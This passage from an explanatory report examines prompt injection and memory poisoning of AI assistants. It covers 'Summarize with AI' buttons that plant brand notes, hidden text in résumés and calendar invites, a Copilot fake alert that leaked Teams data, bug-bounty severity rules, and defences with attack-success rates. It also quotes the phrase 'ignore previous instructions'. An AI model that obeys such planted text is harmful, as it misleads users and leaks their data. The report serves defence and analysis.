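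Microsoft and Reflectiz nevertheless describe the requests as running automatically after a click. That description seems out of date for ChatGPT, but it may be true of other assistants. Copilot Personal ran requests from links automatically until at least January 2026, when Microsoft fixed a flaw that let attackers use such a link to steal data, according to Malwarebytes' *"Reprompt" attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Whether requests run automatically matters for consent, because a user who has to press Enter at least has a chance to read the request.

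### Adware or a share button?

Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that anyone can add to a website. Their best-known promoter is the marketer Metehan Yesilyurt, who calls the method CiteMET, for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable". *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (Yesilyurt, 2025) presents it as a response to falling traffic from Google and offers sample links for five AI services, a link generator and a plugin for WordPress websites. The generator's page, *AI Share Button URL Creator*, advertises it as a way to build a brand's "presence in AI memory".

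Microsoft compares the practice to adware, which is software that shows unwanted advertisements on someone's computer. Like adware, a planted note arrives without the user's informed agreement, persists, and keeps promoting a brand. The comparison is less apt for what the note can do, because an assistant may ignore it, whereas adware forces its advertisements on the user. The user can also delete the note in the settings without removing any software.

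Microsoft also compares the practice to search poisoning, the manipulation of search engines to push a page up the results. The two differ in scale, because a poisoned memory misleads one user, while a poisoned search result can mislead everyone who searches. Microsoft's example is Gootloader, a malware operation that lures searchers to infected pages. The 31 companies were promoting real products, so that example makes them look worse than the evidence justifies.

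Microsoft also links the buttons to an entry in MITRE ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. Microsoft lists them under "AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory" (AML.T0080.000), as a way for an attacker to keep a foothold after the first contact. Such an entry gives defenders a common name for a technique, but it doesn't settle whether a particular company's button is an attack.

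The tool makers describe the same links as marketing. LLMrefs' *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons* compares them to social media buttons and calls the clicks "user-initiated shares". Yesilyurt argues that every website in a search index already feeds AI models, and that the buttons only let a site's owner guide how it does so. After Microsoft's report, the creator of CiteMET told de Wet that the word "remember" was never meant to be coercive (*Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*, 2026).

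The comparison with share buttons is fair for many of Yesilyurt's examples. He suggests that a shop could link to a request to compare its product with alternatives, and a recipe site to a request for substitute ingredients. Neither asks the assistant to remember anything, and both could help the reader. The defence is weaker for links that ask for a lasting note, because nobody has to coerce a user who doesn't know about the note. In Yesilyurt's own plan for Black Friday, a shop would get customers to click beforehand, so that its brand was already in "the AI memory" when they started asking what to buy.

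Marketers, too, have little evidence that the method works. Yesilyurt published screenshots of visits from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, but no comparison with similar pages without buttons. Some of those visits could have come from people who clicked a button, got a summary and followed its link back to the article. Such visits would be useful traffic, but they wouldn't have been caused by anything stored in the assistant's memory.

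*CiteMET Method Part 2* (Yesilyurt, 2025) also recommends adding notes to the page itself that tell AI systems when to cite the site, and says that this "isn't spam" but structured data. Structured data normally describes a page, for example by naming its author and subject, whereas these notes contain instructions. When Yesilyurt tested a page with directions for AI models, ChatGPT didn't follow them.

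### What the user agreed to

The users clicked the button themselves and could usually read the request, either in the link or in the assistant's input box. Whether they agreed to all of it depends on what the button led them to expect. The table compares three buttons described by Reflectiz with one from the marketing data company Similarweb. Similarweb's button was also inspired by Yesilyurt.

| Company | What the request asks for | Does it ask for a lasting note? |
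|---|---|---|
| Similarweb | A summary of the article | No, as the company describes it |
| Payment processor | How the company makes instant payments across borders possible | No |
| Consent software company | A summary, and a tag marking the page as a source of expertise | Yes |
| Web security company | A summary of a comparison with a competitor, and a note that the company is a trusted source | Yes |

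The payment processor's question is slanted because it assumes that the company does what it advertises, but the slant affects only one answer, and the user can see the question above it. Reflectiz therefore calls it aggressive marketing and reserves the word "poisoning" for requests that change the memory without the user's knowledge or consent. That distinction is sensible, but it leaves out a problem with the security company's button. The company invited readers to ask AI instead of taking its word, but its request told the assistant to use only the company's own page. Even without a saved note, readers who wanted a second opinion got an answer based only on what the company said about itself.

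People who click "Summarize with AI" are asking only for a summary, and most would have no reason to check whether the link also changes the advice they will get later. The text in the link is hard to read because web addresses replace spaces and punctuation with symbols. If the assistant sends the request immediately, the user can read it only after it has taken effect. If the user has to press Enter first, there is a stronger argument that they consented, but many people will skim a long request when they think they know its purpose.

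Some readers might be happy to have an assistant remember a favourite recipe site. A company could find out whether its own readers are by offering two buttons, one labelled "Summarise" and the other "Summarise and remember us as a trusted source". If a marketer expects few people to click the second button, they can hardly argue that people who click the first are agreeing to have the assistant remember the company as a trusted source.

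### Deceptive practices under US and EU law

General consumer protection rules could cover these buttons, even though they don't mention AI memory. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices. Under a 1983 policy, the FTC treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Leaving out important information can be enough, and fine print doesn't necessarily correct a misleading headline. The FTC could argue that a button's label misleads users as a headline would, and that the pre-filled request, like fine print, doesn't correct it.

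The company could reply that the user saw the request, and that a click on a free summary isn't a purchase. The FTC wouldn't have to prove that anyone bought anything, but it would need to show that the hidden part was likely to affect consumers' decisions. That case is weak if assistants rarely save the note, or save it but then ignore it, and the measurements that would show this are missing. A claim that the practice is unfair would be harder still, since the FTC would have to show that it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid.

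The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading omissions. These include hiding the commercial purpose of a practice when the context doesn't make it obvious, if this is likely to change the average consumer's decision about a purchase. A visitor to D's website knows that D wants to sell boxes, but has no reason to suspect that D had a part in an assistant's recommendation a month later. The directive also specifically bans search services from hiding payments for a higher ranking, but that rule doesn't cover this case because D doesn't pay the assistant's provider.

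The directive protects only consumers, so it wouldn't help the finance chief in Microsoft's story or the buyer at the food company. A separate EU directive on misleading advertising covers businesses. Under that directive, misleading advertising includes advertising that deceives the people it reaches and is likely to harm a competitor, which here would be the suppliers D displaces.

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have brought a public case over these buttons. The OECD lists them in its incident monitor, but it can't enforce consumer law, and the monitor's contents don't represent its official views. Google's spam policy doesn't cover what a user's assistant remembers.

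### Checking links and memories

Microsoft advises users to hover over a button to see where it leads, and to look for words such as "remember" in the request. This works for an ordinary link but fails if the company uses a link shortener, which Yesilyurt suggests for counting clicks, because the short address doesn't show the request.

Security teams can search for such links automatically. Microsoft published queries that search email, Teams messages and click records for links that send AI assistants requests containing words such as "trusted", "future" or "cite". As published, the queries would miss two of the five sample links in Yesilyurt's article, because those links lead to AI services on google.com and x.com, which are not on the queries' list of addresses. The queries would also flag a harmless request to summarise an article about the future of packaging. They are a reasonable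 way to find links worth checking, but a poor basis for blocking links automatically.

Users can also review what the assistant has stored and delete entries they don't recognise. In ChatGPT, a panel below an answer now lists the memories that influenced it, according to UD's *The Hidden Memory Problem in Every ChatGPT Conversation* (2026). If it works as described, this is more useful than a long list in the settings, because the user sees the note about D alongside the answer it influenced. Deleting the note may not be enough if the assistant also keeps a summary of past chats, because the conversation containing the request in D's link to remember D could survive there.

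All these checks require the user to suspect something, perhaps long after the click. In August 2026, the security company Forcepoint warned that hidden text on a web page can become a "fact" that an AI agent still trusts weeks later in unrelated tasks, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. Assistants would be safer if they recorded where each memory came from and held risky ones until the user confirmed them. For D's button, the assistant could ask before saving anything: "A link on supplier D's website wants me to remember D as a trusted source. Save this?" This would work only if the software treated a pre-filled request as the link's text, not the user's, until the user edited or confirmed it.

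## When a manipulated answer counts as a security bug

Someone who discovers that a hidden line of text can change an assistant's answers can report it to the company that runs the assistant. Staff triage the report by deciding whether it describes a security vulnerability, how serious it is and which team should handle it. Many companies also run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for such reports, and publish rules on what they will pay for. These rules show how a company distinguishes a security bug from an answer that is merely wrong.

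As a working definition, a security failure occurs when an outsider with no authority over the output chose it, and someone else's decision or system was exposed to it. Supplier D's planted line meets this definition if it succeeds and a buyer relies on the ranking. If the buyer's assistant instead misreads a delivery time and ranks a slow supplier first, that is a quality failure, because no outsider chose the result. Bounty programmes usually require more than this definition does before they pay.

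### Microsoft grades the result

Microsoft publishes a table of severity ratings for vulnerabilities in AI systems. It defines prompt injection as injecting instructions that cause unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact", and the rating depends on that impact. An injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something first, it is Important. The rating is lower if the attacker can only influence or manipulate the output, which is all that supplier D does.

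Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* bases its rewards on severity ratings. It pays $2,000 to $8,000 for a Critical flaw that manipulates a model's responses, $1,250 to $4,000 for an Important one, $250 to $1,000 for a Moderate one and nothing for a Low one. A Critical SQL injection earns up to $20,000. For a hacking event in February and March 2026, Microsoft paid only for Critical and Important flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for workplaces. A researcher who finds a working prompt injection therefore has much more reason to try to steal data with it than to test whether it can also change a ranking.

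Microsoft assesses content problems separately from security vulnerabilities, and marks them as in or out of scope without a severity rating. One of its content categories covers false or misleading material meant to deceive the public, and another covers unequal treatment of demographic groups. A manipulated answer could count as both a security vulnerability and a content problem, since the injection causes the misleading text.

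Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* explained the reasoning behind the ratings in 2023. It treats adding text to a model's input as a vulnerability if the text is a command that makes the model perform a completely different task, but not if the text is just irrelevant information. Microsoft said it would assign higher severity if other users saw the manipulated response, or if someone used it to make decisions affecting them.

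A hidden list of skills in a résumé falls between those two examples, because the list is relevant to the job and the model is still doing its proper task. Microsoft had a second category for altered inputs that produce wrong outputs, but the alteration had to work consistently. That requirement makes sense for someone who has to reproduce a bug, but it also helps attackers, because text that fools a malware checker one time in three is still worth planting.

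### What Google pays for

Google's 2023 criteria came closer to covering rankings. They covered any prompt injection into a tool whose response is "used to make decisions that directly affect victim users", as well as attacks that could reliably make a security control misclassify something. They excluded factual errors that users produced in their own sessions, which Google directed to a separate reporting channel.

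These criteria belonged to a Google programme for abuse risks. According to its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, whereas an abuse risk is often inherent to a useful feature and needs safeguards against large-scale exploitation. In one example, which involved no AI, Google would pay for a technique that changes a business's score on Google Maps through fake reviews that its systems miss, but not for a tip that one business seems to have fake ratings. The same distinction works for AI answers, where a method that moves any product to the top of a list is a finding about the system, while a screenshot of one odd recommendation is a complaint about an answer.

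In October 2025, Google moved AI-related abuse issues into a new programme that covers both abuse and security. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) says that people should report concerns about content through each product's feedback function. These reports record the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

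The new programme still emphasises changes to a victim's account. Its top category covers attacks that modify "the victim's account or data with a clear security impact", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Google pays up to $20,000, before bonuses, for these attacks on flagship products such as Search and Gemini. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists other attacks in scope, including data theft and lasting denial of service. That list has no equivalent of the 2023 criterion about decisions that affect victims, so a researcher who reports a manipulated ranking may have lost the clearest way to claim a reward.

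SecurityWeek reports that prompt injection is outside the scope of Google's programme, while TechRadar lists it among the vulnerabilities covered. Excluding it completely would make little sense, because injection is one of the main ways to make an assistant change a victim's data. Google probably pays according to what an injection achieves, and refers reports to product feedback when the injection changes only an answer.

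Google pays bounties for reports of lasting manipulation of a victim's "AI environment", which presumably includes an assistant's memory. Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* lists a maximum reward of $5,000 for what it calls context manipulation, apparently the same category.

This looks like a change in Google's position. Johann Rehberger had earlier shown that a document could plant false memories in Gemini when a user asked for a summary. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* reports that Google rated this an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact. Under the abuse programme's rules, that rating earned public credit but no money. Rehberger objected that false memories could still do considerable harm to an individual user. But Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection to Corrupt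 Gemini's Long-Term Memory* quotes him acknowledging that Gemini displays a message when it saves a memory, although many users might ignore it.

### NIST's integrity attacks

In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks on AI by the property that the attacker violates. One of these properties is integrity, which in security usually means that nobody has altered information without permission. For generative AI, the report defines an integrity violation as interference that forces a system "to misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that serves the attacker.

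This covers nearly everything supplier D might want. The catalogue's examples include false summaries, suppressed sources and recommendations of fraudulent products, none of which requires stolen data or an unauthorised action. The catalogue excludes ordinary inaccuracy because that occurs without an attacker.

Vassilev and colleagues also point out that in an indirect injection, the model's main user is often the victim. That complicates any rule that excludes errors in a person's own session. A false answer may look the same on screen whether the user tricked the chatbot or the answer came from a web page it retrieved. A useful bug report therefore has to show where the text that caused the answer came from.

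*Securing AI Systems* (2025) criticises the catalogue for listing the same attacks twice, once as indirect prompt injection and once as misaligned outputs. The entries do overlap, which could confuse someone looking for a single label, but one describes the attacker's method and the other describes the result. Anyone triaging a report needs both, since the same planted sentence could distort a summary in one product and leak a file in another. The catalogue lacks a measure of severity. NIST deliberately leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on how the system is used.

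### A false organiser and a fake alert

In September 2025, the security company FireTail reported to Google that Gemini could read text that its users could not see. The technique, called ASCII smuggling, uses characters that a computer stores but does not display. Viktor Markopoulos of FireTail, writing as vict0ni in *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, describes a calendar invitation with the visible title "Meeting". Gemini gave the title as "Meeting. It is optional." Hidden text could also replace the meeting's link and organiser, and in one test it named Barack Obama as the sender. This worked even if the recipient had not accepted the invitation.

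Google took no action, according to Cybersecurity News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google as telling FireTail that the technique "can only result in social engineering" (deceiving a person instead of breaking into a system). TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that Google considered this the user's responsibility.

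Google's view has some merit. Anyone who can send an invitation can also put a lie in its visible title, and an attacker who can no longer use these characters can hide text in other ways, such as white type. But a user who suspects a visible lie can check it against the organiser's name in the calendar. Here the calendar showed the right organiser and Gemini named someone else. The sender was entitled to call the meeting optional, but not to choose whom Gemini named as the organiser. A partial fix also seems to have been available. FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the technique, apparently by removing the characters, while Grok and DeepSeek shared Gemini's weakness.

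Microsoft treated a similar report as a vulnerability a few months later. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* describes emails whose text made Copilot add a fake security alert to its summary, much as Figueroa had reported for Gemini. A crude attempt failed with Outlook's summary button, while Copilot in Teams was the most susceptible. Microsoft received the report on 23 January 2026, reproduced the behaviour within five days and finished fixing it on 11 March. It then published the flaw as CVE-2026-26133, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

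In Permiso's tests, Copilot not only showed the fake alert but also searched the victim's recent Teams messages and put their content into the attacker's link, so a click could send it out of the company. The official entry, reproduced by GCVE (2026), describes the flaw as a way to disclose information. PT Security's *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.1 out of 10, with a high loss of confidentiality and a low loss of integrity.

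The standard scoring formula shows how much the leak contributed. For a flaw that is as easy to exploit as this one and doesn't interrupt the service, the score is:

2.84 + 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I)], rounded up to one decimal place

C is the loss of confidentiality and I is the loss of integrity. Each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high.

| Version of the flaw | Confidentiality loss | Integrity loss | Score |
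|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded, with the leak | High | Low | 7.1 |
| Fake alert only | None | Low | 4.3 |
| Fake alert only, with integrity rated as high | None | High | 6.5 |

Scores of 7.0 or higher count as high severity. Without the leak, the flaw would have stayed in the medium range, no matter how seriously an analyst took the fake alert. So the two cases don't show that Microsoft is stricter than Google about false answers, because Microsoft might have treated a fake alert alone differently.

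### Noise, breach or consequence

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, runs a bounty programme for Copilot, its assistant for programmers. The programme gives no reward for a report that shows only that untrusted text can influence Copilot's output. The report has to demonstrate a more concrete effect, such as access to another customer's code or an action that skipped a required confirmation.

The case for this rule is mostly practical. It is already well known that planted text can steer a model, so a company learns little from another example. Blocking that example doesn't help much either, because a program like SIREN can find a new one in an afternoon. Reviewing these reports would also leave staff less time for flaws they can fix. Rankings have no agreed correct order, so it is hard to prove that a particular result is a bug. GitHub also argues that the user makes the final decision ("Copilot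 proposes; you decide").

That last argument is stronger for code than for rankings. A programmer can read the change that Copilot proposes before accepting it, but a buyer reading a list of ten suppliers can't see the one that a planted line removed. The practical argument is also weaker than it seems, because although nobody can yet stop a model from ever following planted text, companies can close particular routes, as OpenAI did when it stopped links from sending requests automatically. A bounty programme could reject reports of new wordings and still pay for reports of new routes.

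Others hold that a forced output is itself a breach, regardless of its consequences. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues at Microsoft (2019) wrote that an attack breaches input integrity if it makes a system misclassify its input, even when the attacker gains no access to anything. Their examples include getting a malicious file past a detector and pushing harmless email into the spam folder. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, likewise treats inputs an attacker designs to force a specific output as a breach of integrity. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) extends the idea to prompt injection.

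This view fits how security professionals treat stolen data. A company whose customer records leak has had a breach even if the thief never opens the file, so it would be odd to ignore a forged ranking until somebody loses money. The view also suits products that only rank or label things, because an outsider who controls a re-ranker's order controls everything the product does.

Outsiders can often change the output legitimately, as when D moves up by lowering its price. To call a change a breach, we therefore have to identify what the outsider had no right to alter. In the case of "rank D first", it was the buyer's instruction, which D replaced with its own. With a hidden list of certificates, it is much less clear what D had no right to alter.

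A third group looks at what happens after the output. Microsoft (2024) argued that the severity of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules, should depend on "the consequence of the overall event". Harmful text that only one user sees is a limited incident, but the same text is more serious if it triggers automated actions or reaches other people. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) applies similar reasoning to security tests. It argues that a successful attack on a model compromises the larger system only if it defeats the system's purpose, which for a recruiter's tool would be finding the best applicants.

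This is the most convincing account of severity, but it leaves unclear who is responsible. The company that sells the model may not know that a customer has connected it to an ordering system, and the customer may not know that the seller has classified the weakness as minor. Each can reasonably expect the other to deal with it. Both companies may also overlook the people who lose out. Microsoft's and Google's rules refer to harm to users, but the supplier in eleventh place isn't a user of the assistant, and neither is a job applicant whom a recruiter's software has dropped from a shortlist.

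The three views are partly compatible. A company can record a forced ranking as a breach of integrity, judge its severity by what depended on the ranking, and still decline to pay for yet another sentence that produces one. A recruiter whose shortlist has changed has a security problem even if a bounty programme rejects the report, because GitHub's rule determines only who gets a reward.

### Five questions

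The answers to five questions can separate a security failure from a poor answer, and a serious failure from a minor one.

1. Who chose the output? To find out, someone can run the system repeatedly with and without the suspicious text. If D comes first in 90% of runs with the text and 30% without it, the text accounts for about two-thirds of D's first places, since (90 − 30) / 90 = 0.67. One run of each would prove very little.
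2. By what right? A seller may describe its own product, and an operator may give its own system instructions. Neither a seller nor an applicant may give orders to someone else's assistant, or put words in the mouth of its user or maker.
3. Could the affected person see it? That includes the planted text, its author and its effect. A buyer might see D's claim but not the name that disappeared from the list.
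4. What relied on it? A person, a cut-off or a program might have used the output, or it might have gone straight into a drawer.
5. Can anyone undo it? People can correct a label in seconds, but they can't recall a leaked password or rerun a hiring round that ended months ago.

A manipulated answer is a security failure only if an outsider determined the output without the right to do so, and someone else relied on it or was about to. The severity depends on whether people could see the manipulation, how much was at stake, and whether anyone can reverse the result. The outsider need not have acted dishonestly. If an applicant unknowingly uses a template with a hidden command, the employer's ranking is just as wrong as if the applicant had added the command on purpose.

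### One false label in three systems

Suppose a program that steals passwords contains a comment that makes an LLM label the program "safe". Three companies use the same model to check files. The first shows the label to an employee, who then decides whether to open the file. The second uses the labels to decide which files its analysts check first. The third automatically installs any program labeled "safe".

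| Question | An employee reads the label | Software sorts by the label | Software acts on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the output? | The malware's author | The malware's author | The malware's author |
| By what right? | None | None | None |
| Could the affected person see it? | The label, but not the comment | Only if an analyst reaches that file | No, unless someone reads the logs |
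| What relied on it? | The employee's decision | The order of the analysts' work | The installation |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, until the employee opens the file | Yes, if an analyst checks the file before anyone runs it | Only partly, because the passwords may be gone |

All three cases are security failures, and the model makes the same mistake in each. Under a rule like GitHub's, only the third company's case would clearly qualify for a reward, because the program ran without anyone's confirmation. Because a malware checker is a security control, Google's 2023 criteria could have covered all three cases if the comment worked reliably. In Microsoft's table, the first two would probably count as influencing the output, and the third might count as a privileged action.

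The second company's risk is easy to underestimate because it can truthfully say that people make every decision and no software acts on the labels. If 1,000 files arrive each day and the analysts only have time for the 50 that look worst, they will almost never see a file labelled "safe", so sorting has nearly the same effect on that file as closing the case. The first company's employee at least sees the file and its label, and might wonder why a stranger has sent a program.

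### The earlier cases

Most of the earlier cases depend on one or two of these questions. The table treats a manipulation as successful only where someone has shown that it worked.

| Case | The answer that matters most | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A passage that orders a re-ranker to put it first | The writer has no authority over the order | Security failure, serious if an assistant answers from the top passage alone |
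| A hidden command in a résumé | Neither the recruiter nor the other applicants can see it | Security failure, hard to undo after a shortlist |
| A hidden request for praise in a scientific paper | Authors have no authority over their own reviews | Security failure if the review changes |
| The phrases that ICML hid in papers | The organisers set the rules for reviewing | Not a security failure |
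| A paper rewritten to read better | Everything is visible, and authors may improve their wording | Quality failure in the reviewer |
| Elliott's court filing in Connecticut | No AI output relied on the text | Attempt only |
| A fake Google warning in an email summary | The sender has no right to speak for Google | Security failure, serious if the reader gives away a password |
| Malware that makes a model refuse to analyse it | The surrounding software may treat a missing verdict as "safe" | Security failure, mainly of availability |
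| The "military glasses" advertisement | Nobody has shown that a checker approved it | Attempt only |
| A hidden command on a product page | The seller replaces the shopper's request | Security failure, usually small for each shopper |
| A "Summarize with AI" button that also saves a recommendation | The user agreed to a summary only | Security failure if the note affects later advice |

ICML's organisers hid their text just as the authors did, but a conference has the authority to check whether its reviewers follow its rules. That authority would not extend to hidden text that raised the scores of papers by the organisers' friends.

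A résumé that lists real skills in text hidden from the recruiter is harder to classify. The applicant is entitled to claim the skills, and the employer may get a better shortlist. But the recruiter can't see what raised the applicant's ranking, which makes this a security failure, though a mild one. If the skills are invented, hiding the text also keeps the false claim from the recruiter, who is best placed to catch it.

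Visible false claims are the hardest cases, and they show that the working definition is too broad. An applicant who invents a job in ordinary black type meets the definition of a security failure, because they have influenced the ranking, have no right to lie, and may well get an interview as a result. But the software has compared the applicant's stated experience with the job's requirements, as the employer wanted, and a human reader would have made the same mistake. The applicant has committed fraud, which the employer would normally deal with by calling the previous company.

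It makes more sense to count a visible lie as a security failure only when the system was supposed to detect lies. A phishing detector that clears a page because the page claims to be a training exercise has failed at the job its owner needed it for, even if the claim was in plain view. A résumé ranker built with no way to check references was never offered as a way to catch false claims, so ranking a dishonest applicant highly would not count as a security failure.

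Thomas Germain's hot-dog article falls on the milder side of that line. He chose the answer the AI services gave, but he published the claim on a public page under his own name, and nobody's money or health depended on it. The services repeated one man's praise of himself as fact, which is mainly a quality failure. Three false pages about retirement accounts, made to look like the work of independent experts, are much closer to an attack. They hide who wrote them, and readers rely on AI search partly to choose trustworthy sources. Someone who moves their savings on that advice may not be able to get them back.

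## What protects a decision that relies on AI output

A recruiter or buyer who relies on an AI ranking can rarely change the model behind it, but they can choose which text reaches the model, how it compares the documents, and what has to happen before anyone acts on the answer. These choices stop different kinds of manipulation.

| Protection | An order that promotes the writer | Text that pushes a rival down | False evidence in the writer's favour |
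|---|---|---|---|
| Separating instructions from data | Usually stops it | Stops orders, but not false claims | No effect |
| Removing text that readers can't see | Stops it if hidden | Stops it if hidden | Stops it if hidden |
| Scoring each document alone | No effect | Stops it | No effect |
| Checking claims against independent sources | No effect | Catches false claims | Catches it |
| Removing a document and running the ranking again | Shows its influence | Shows its influence | Shows its influence, but not that it is false |

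Approvals limit what a bad ranking can cause. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends requiring a person's approval for payments, data exports and access changes. That would stop an agent from ordering on its own, but a buyer may still approve an order from the wrong supplier.

### Separate slots for instructions and data

Software can put the buyer's request and the suppliers' pages into separate slots, divided by reserved markers. It deletes any copies of the markers from the pages so that supplier D can't end its own slot early and add text to the buyer's slot.

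The model also has to learn what the slots mean. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes several methods. StruQ trains the model to follow instructions only from the request slot, using examples where the data contains a planted order and the right answer ignores it. SecAlign trains the model to prefer an answer that does the user's task over one that obeys the planted order. Instruction Hierarchy trains it to give some sources of instructions priority over others. Spotlighting needs no training because it changes how the untrusted text looks. Roy and colleagues did something similar by replacing every space in a résumé with a special character.

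*LTBD* (2026) reports how StruQ-style training affected several small open models, two of which are shown in the table. SEP is the unrelated-probe test from *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, and AlpacaFarm and CyberSecEval2 are other test sets. Answer quality is the percentage of answers that beat a reference answer.

| Measure (%) | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Qwen2.5 7B, before | Qwen2.5 7B, after |
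|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, AlpacaFarm | 55.3 | 0.0 | 93.8 | 1.4 |
| Attack success, SEP | 74.5 | 1.5 | 86.6 | 3.9 |
| Attack success, CyberSecEval2 | 45.5 | 7.3 | 50.9 | 23.6 |
| Answer quality, AlpacaFarm | 33.8 | 28.0 | 37.7 | 33.5 |

The training nearly eliminated successful attacks on two of the tests, but on CyberSecEval2 almost a quarter still worked against Qwen2.5. Both models gave somewhat worse answers to ordinary requests.

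*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and have no enforced separation between them. This supports David C's view that no complete fix exists. But a defence that fails once in a thousand attempts would still be very useful.

Most employers rent a model over the internet and can't retrain it, but they can put markers around each résumé and tell the model to treat everything between them as data, not instructions. Barach tested this on 72 synthetic résumés with planted text, using a simple program in place of a real model. None of the planted text changed the result, because Barach had written the program to ignore instructions between the markers. Barach acknowledges this and expects a real model to respect the markers only partially.

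Filters that look for suspicious wording can supplement the fence, but they may also flag honest text. An applicant who has worked on AI security might well mention "ignore previous instructions" in a résumé. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* describes NotInject, a test set of harmless requests that contain such trigger words. An employer could build a similar set from its own old résumés.

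### Why separation doesn't stop false evidence

Even if the separation works perfectly, D's page can claim a food-safety certificate that D doesn't have. The model follows the buyer's instructions correctly when it treats the claim as data, compares it with the buyer's criteria, and ranks D higher.

Researchers judge these defences by whether the model follows planted instructions. In *SecPO* (2026), for example, an attack succeeds if the model completes the planted task. A false certificate contains no task, so a model could score perfectly on such a test and still treat every false claim it reads as true. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) lists phrases that could sway a shopping assistant without giving it an instruction, such as "#1 Best Seller" and "Over 100k+ Sold". A filter can't simply delete these phrases, because they are true and useful for some products.

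In Chen and colleagues' tests, hidden instructions hardly ever worked, while false sources that supported each other often did. The résumé detectors showed that removing text readers can't see helps against hidden evidence, but all of those false sources could be visible.

### What the system cards measure

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the system card (the developer's published safety results) for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. On a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time on the first attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time. The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios in which it operated a web browser.

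OpenAI reports that its later model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. That doesn't show how well it resists prompt injection, because in a jailbreak the user, not a third party, tries to get the model to break its rules.

A low success rate for injection attacks in one setting is weak evidence of a low rate in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Resistance to injections doesn't improve steadily either. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for disclosing only quietly, under a reassuring headline, that Mythos 5 had become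 worse at blocking them.

The figures above measure unwanted actions, not biased rankings. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 puts prompt injection under "agentic safety", next to the malicious use of coding agents (Anthropic). OpenAI illustrates the danger with an agent that finds bank statements in a user's email and sends them to an attacker. In a sample attack it published, a planted document contains an outside upload address and a passage written to look like the model's own reasoning.

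On the Gray Swan test, attackers got past Claude Sonnet 5 within 15 attempts in 5.9% of cases. In Caville and colleagues' experiment, repeated edits to a web page moved a chosen business to the top of the model's recommendations within 20 attempts in 26% of trials. The two tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but someone buying a ranking tool shouldn't read the 5.9% as the risk of a manipulated ranking.

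### Scoring each document alone

In pointwise ranking, the model scores each document separately, here against fixed criteria, and ordinary software sorts the documents by score. Researchers often calculate these scores from the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, but Yin and colleagues note that many commercial models do not provide them. An employer can instead ask the model to write a score, although this may produce many ties.

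Scoring each item separately also prevents an error that involves no attacker and arises only when a model compares items. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 acted as recruiters. The models were more likely to choose one of two equally strong candidates when the list also included a third who was clearly worse than that candidate.

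Suppose an employer has ten candidates and three interview places. The criteria allow 40 points for experience, 40 for skills and 20 for certificates. Candidate H honestly earns 66 points and comes eighth. H then tries two kinds of planted instruction, one to take 30 points off every other candidate and the other to give H 95. The table assumes that the model follows these instructions whenever it can.

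| Candidate | No planted text | H lowers rivals, all read together | H lowers rivals, each scored alone | H raises own score, each scored alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91 | 61 | 91 | 91 |
| B | 88 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
| C | 84 | 54 | 84 | 84 |
| D | 80 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| E | 77 | 47 | 77 | 77 |
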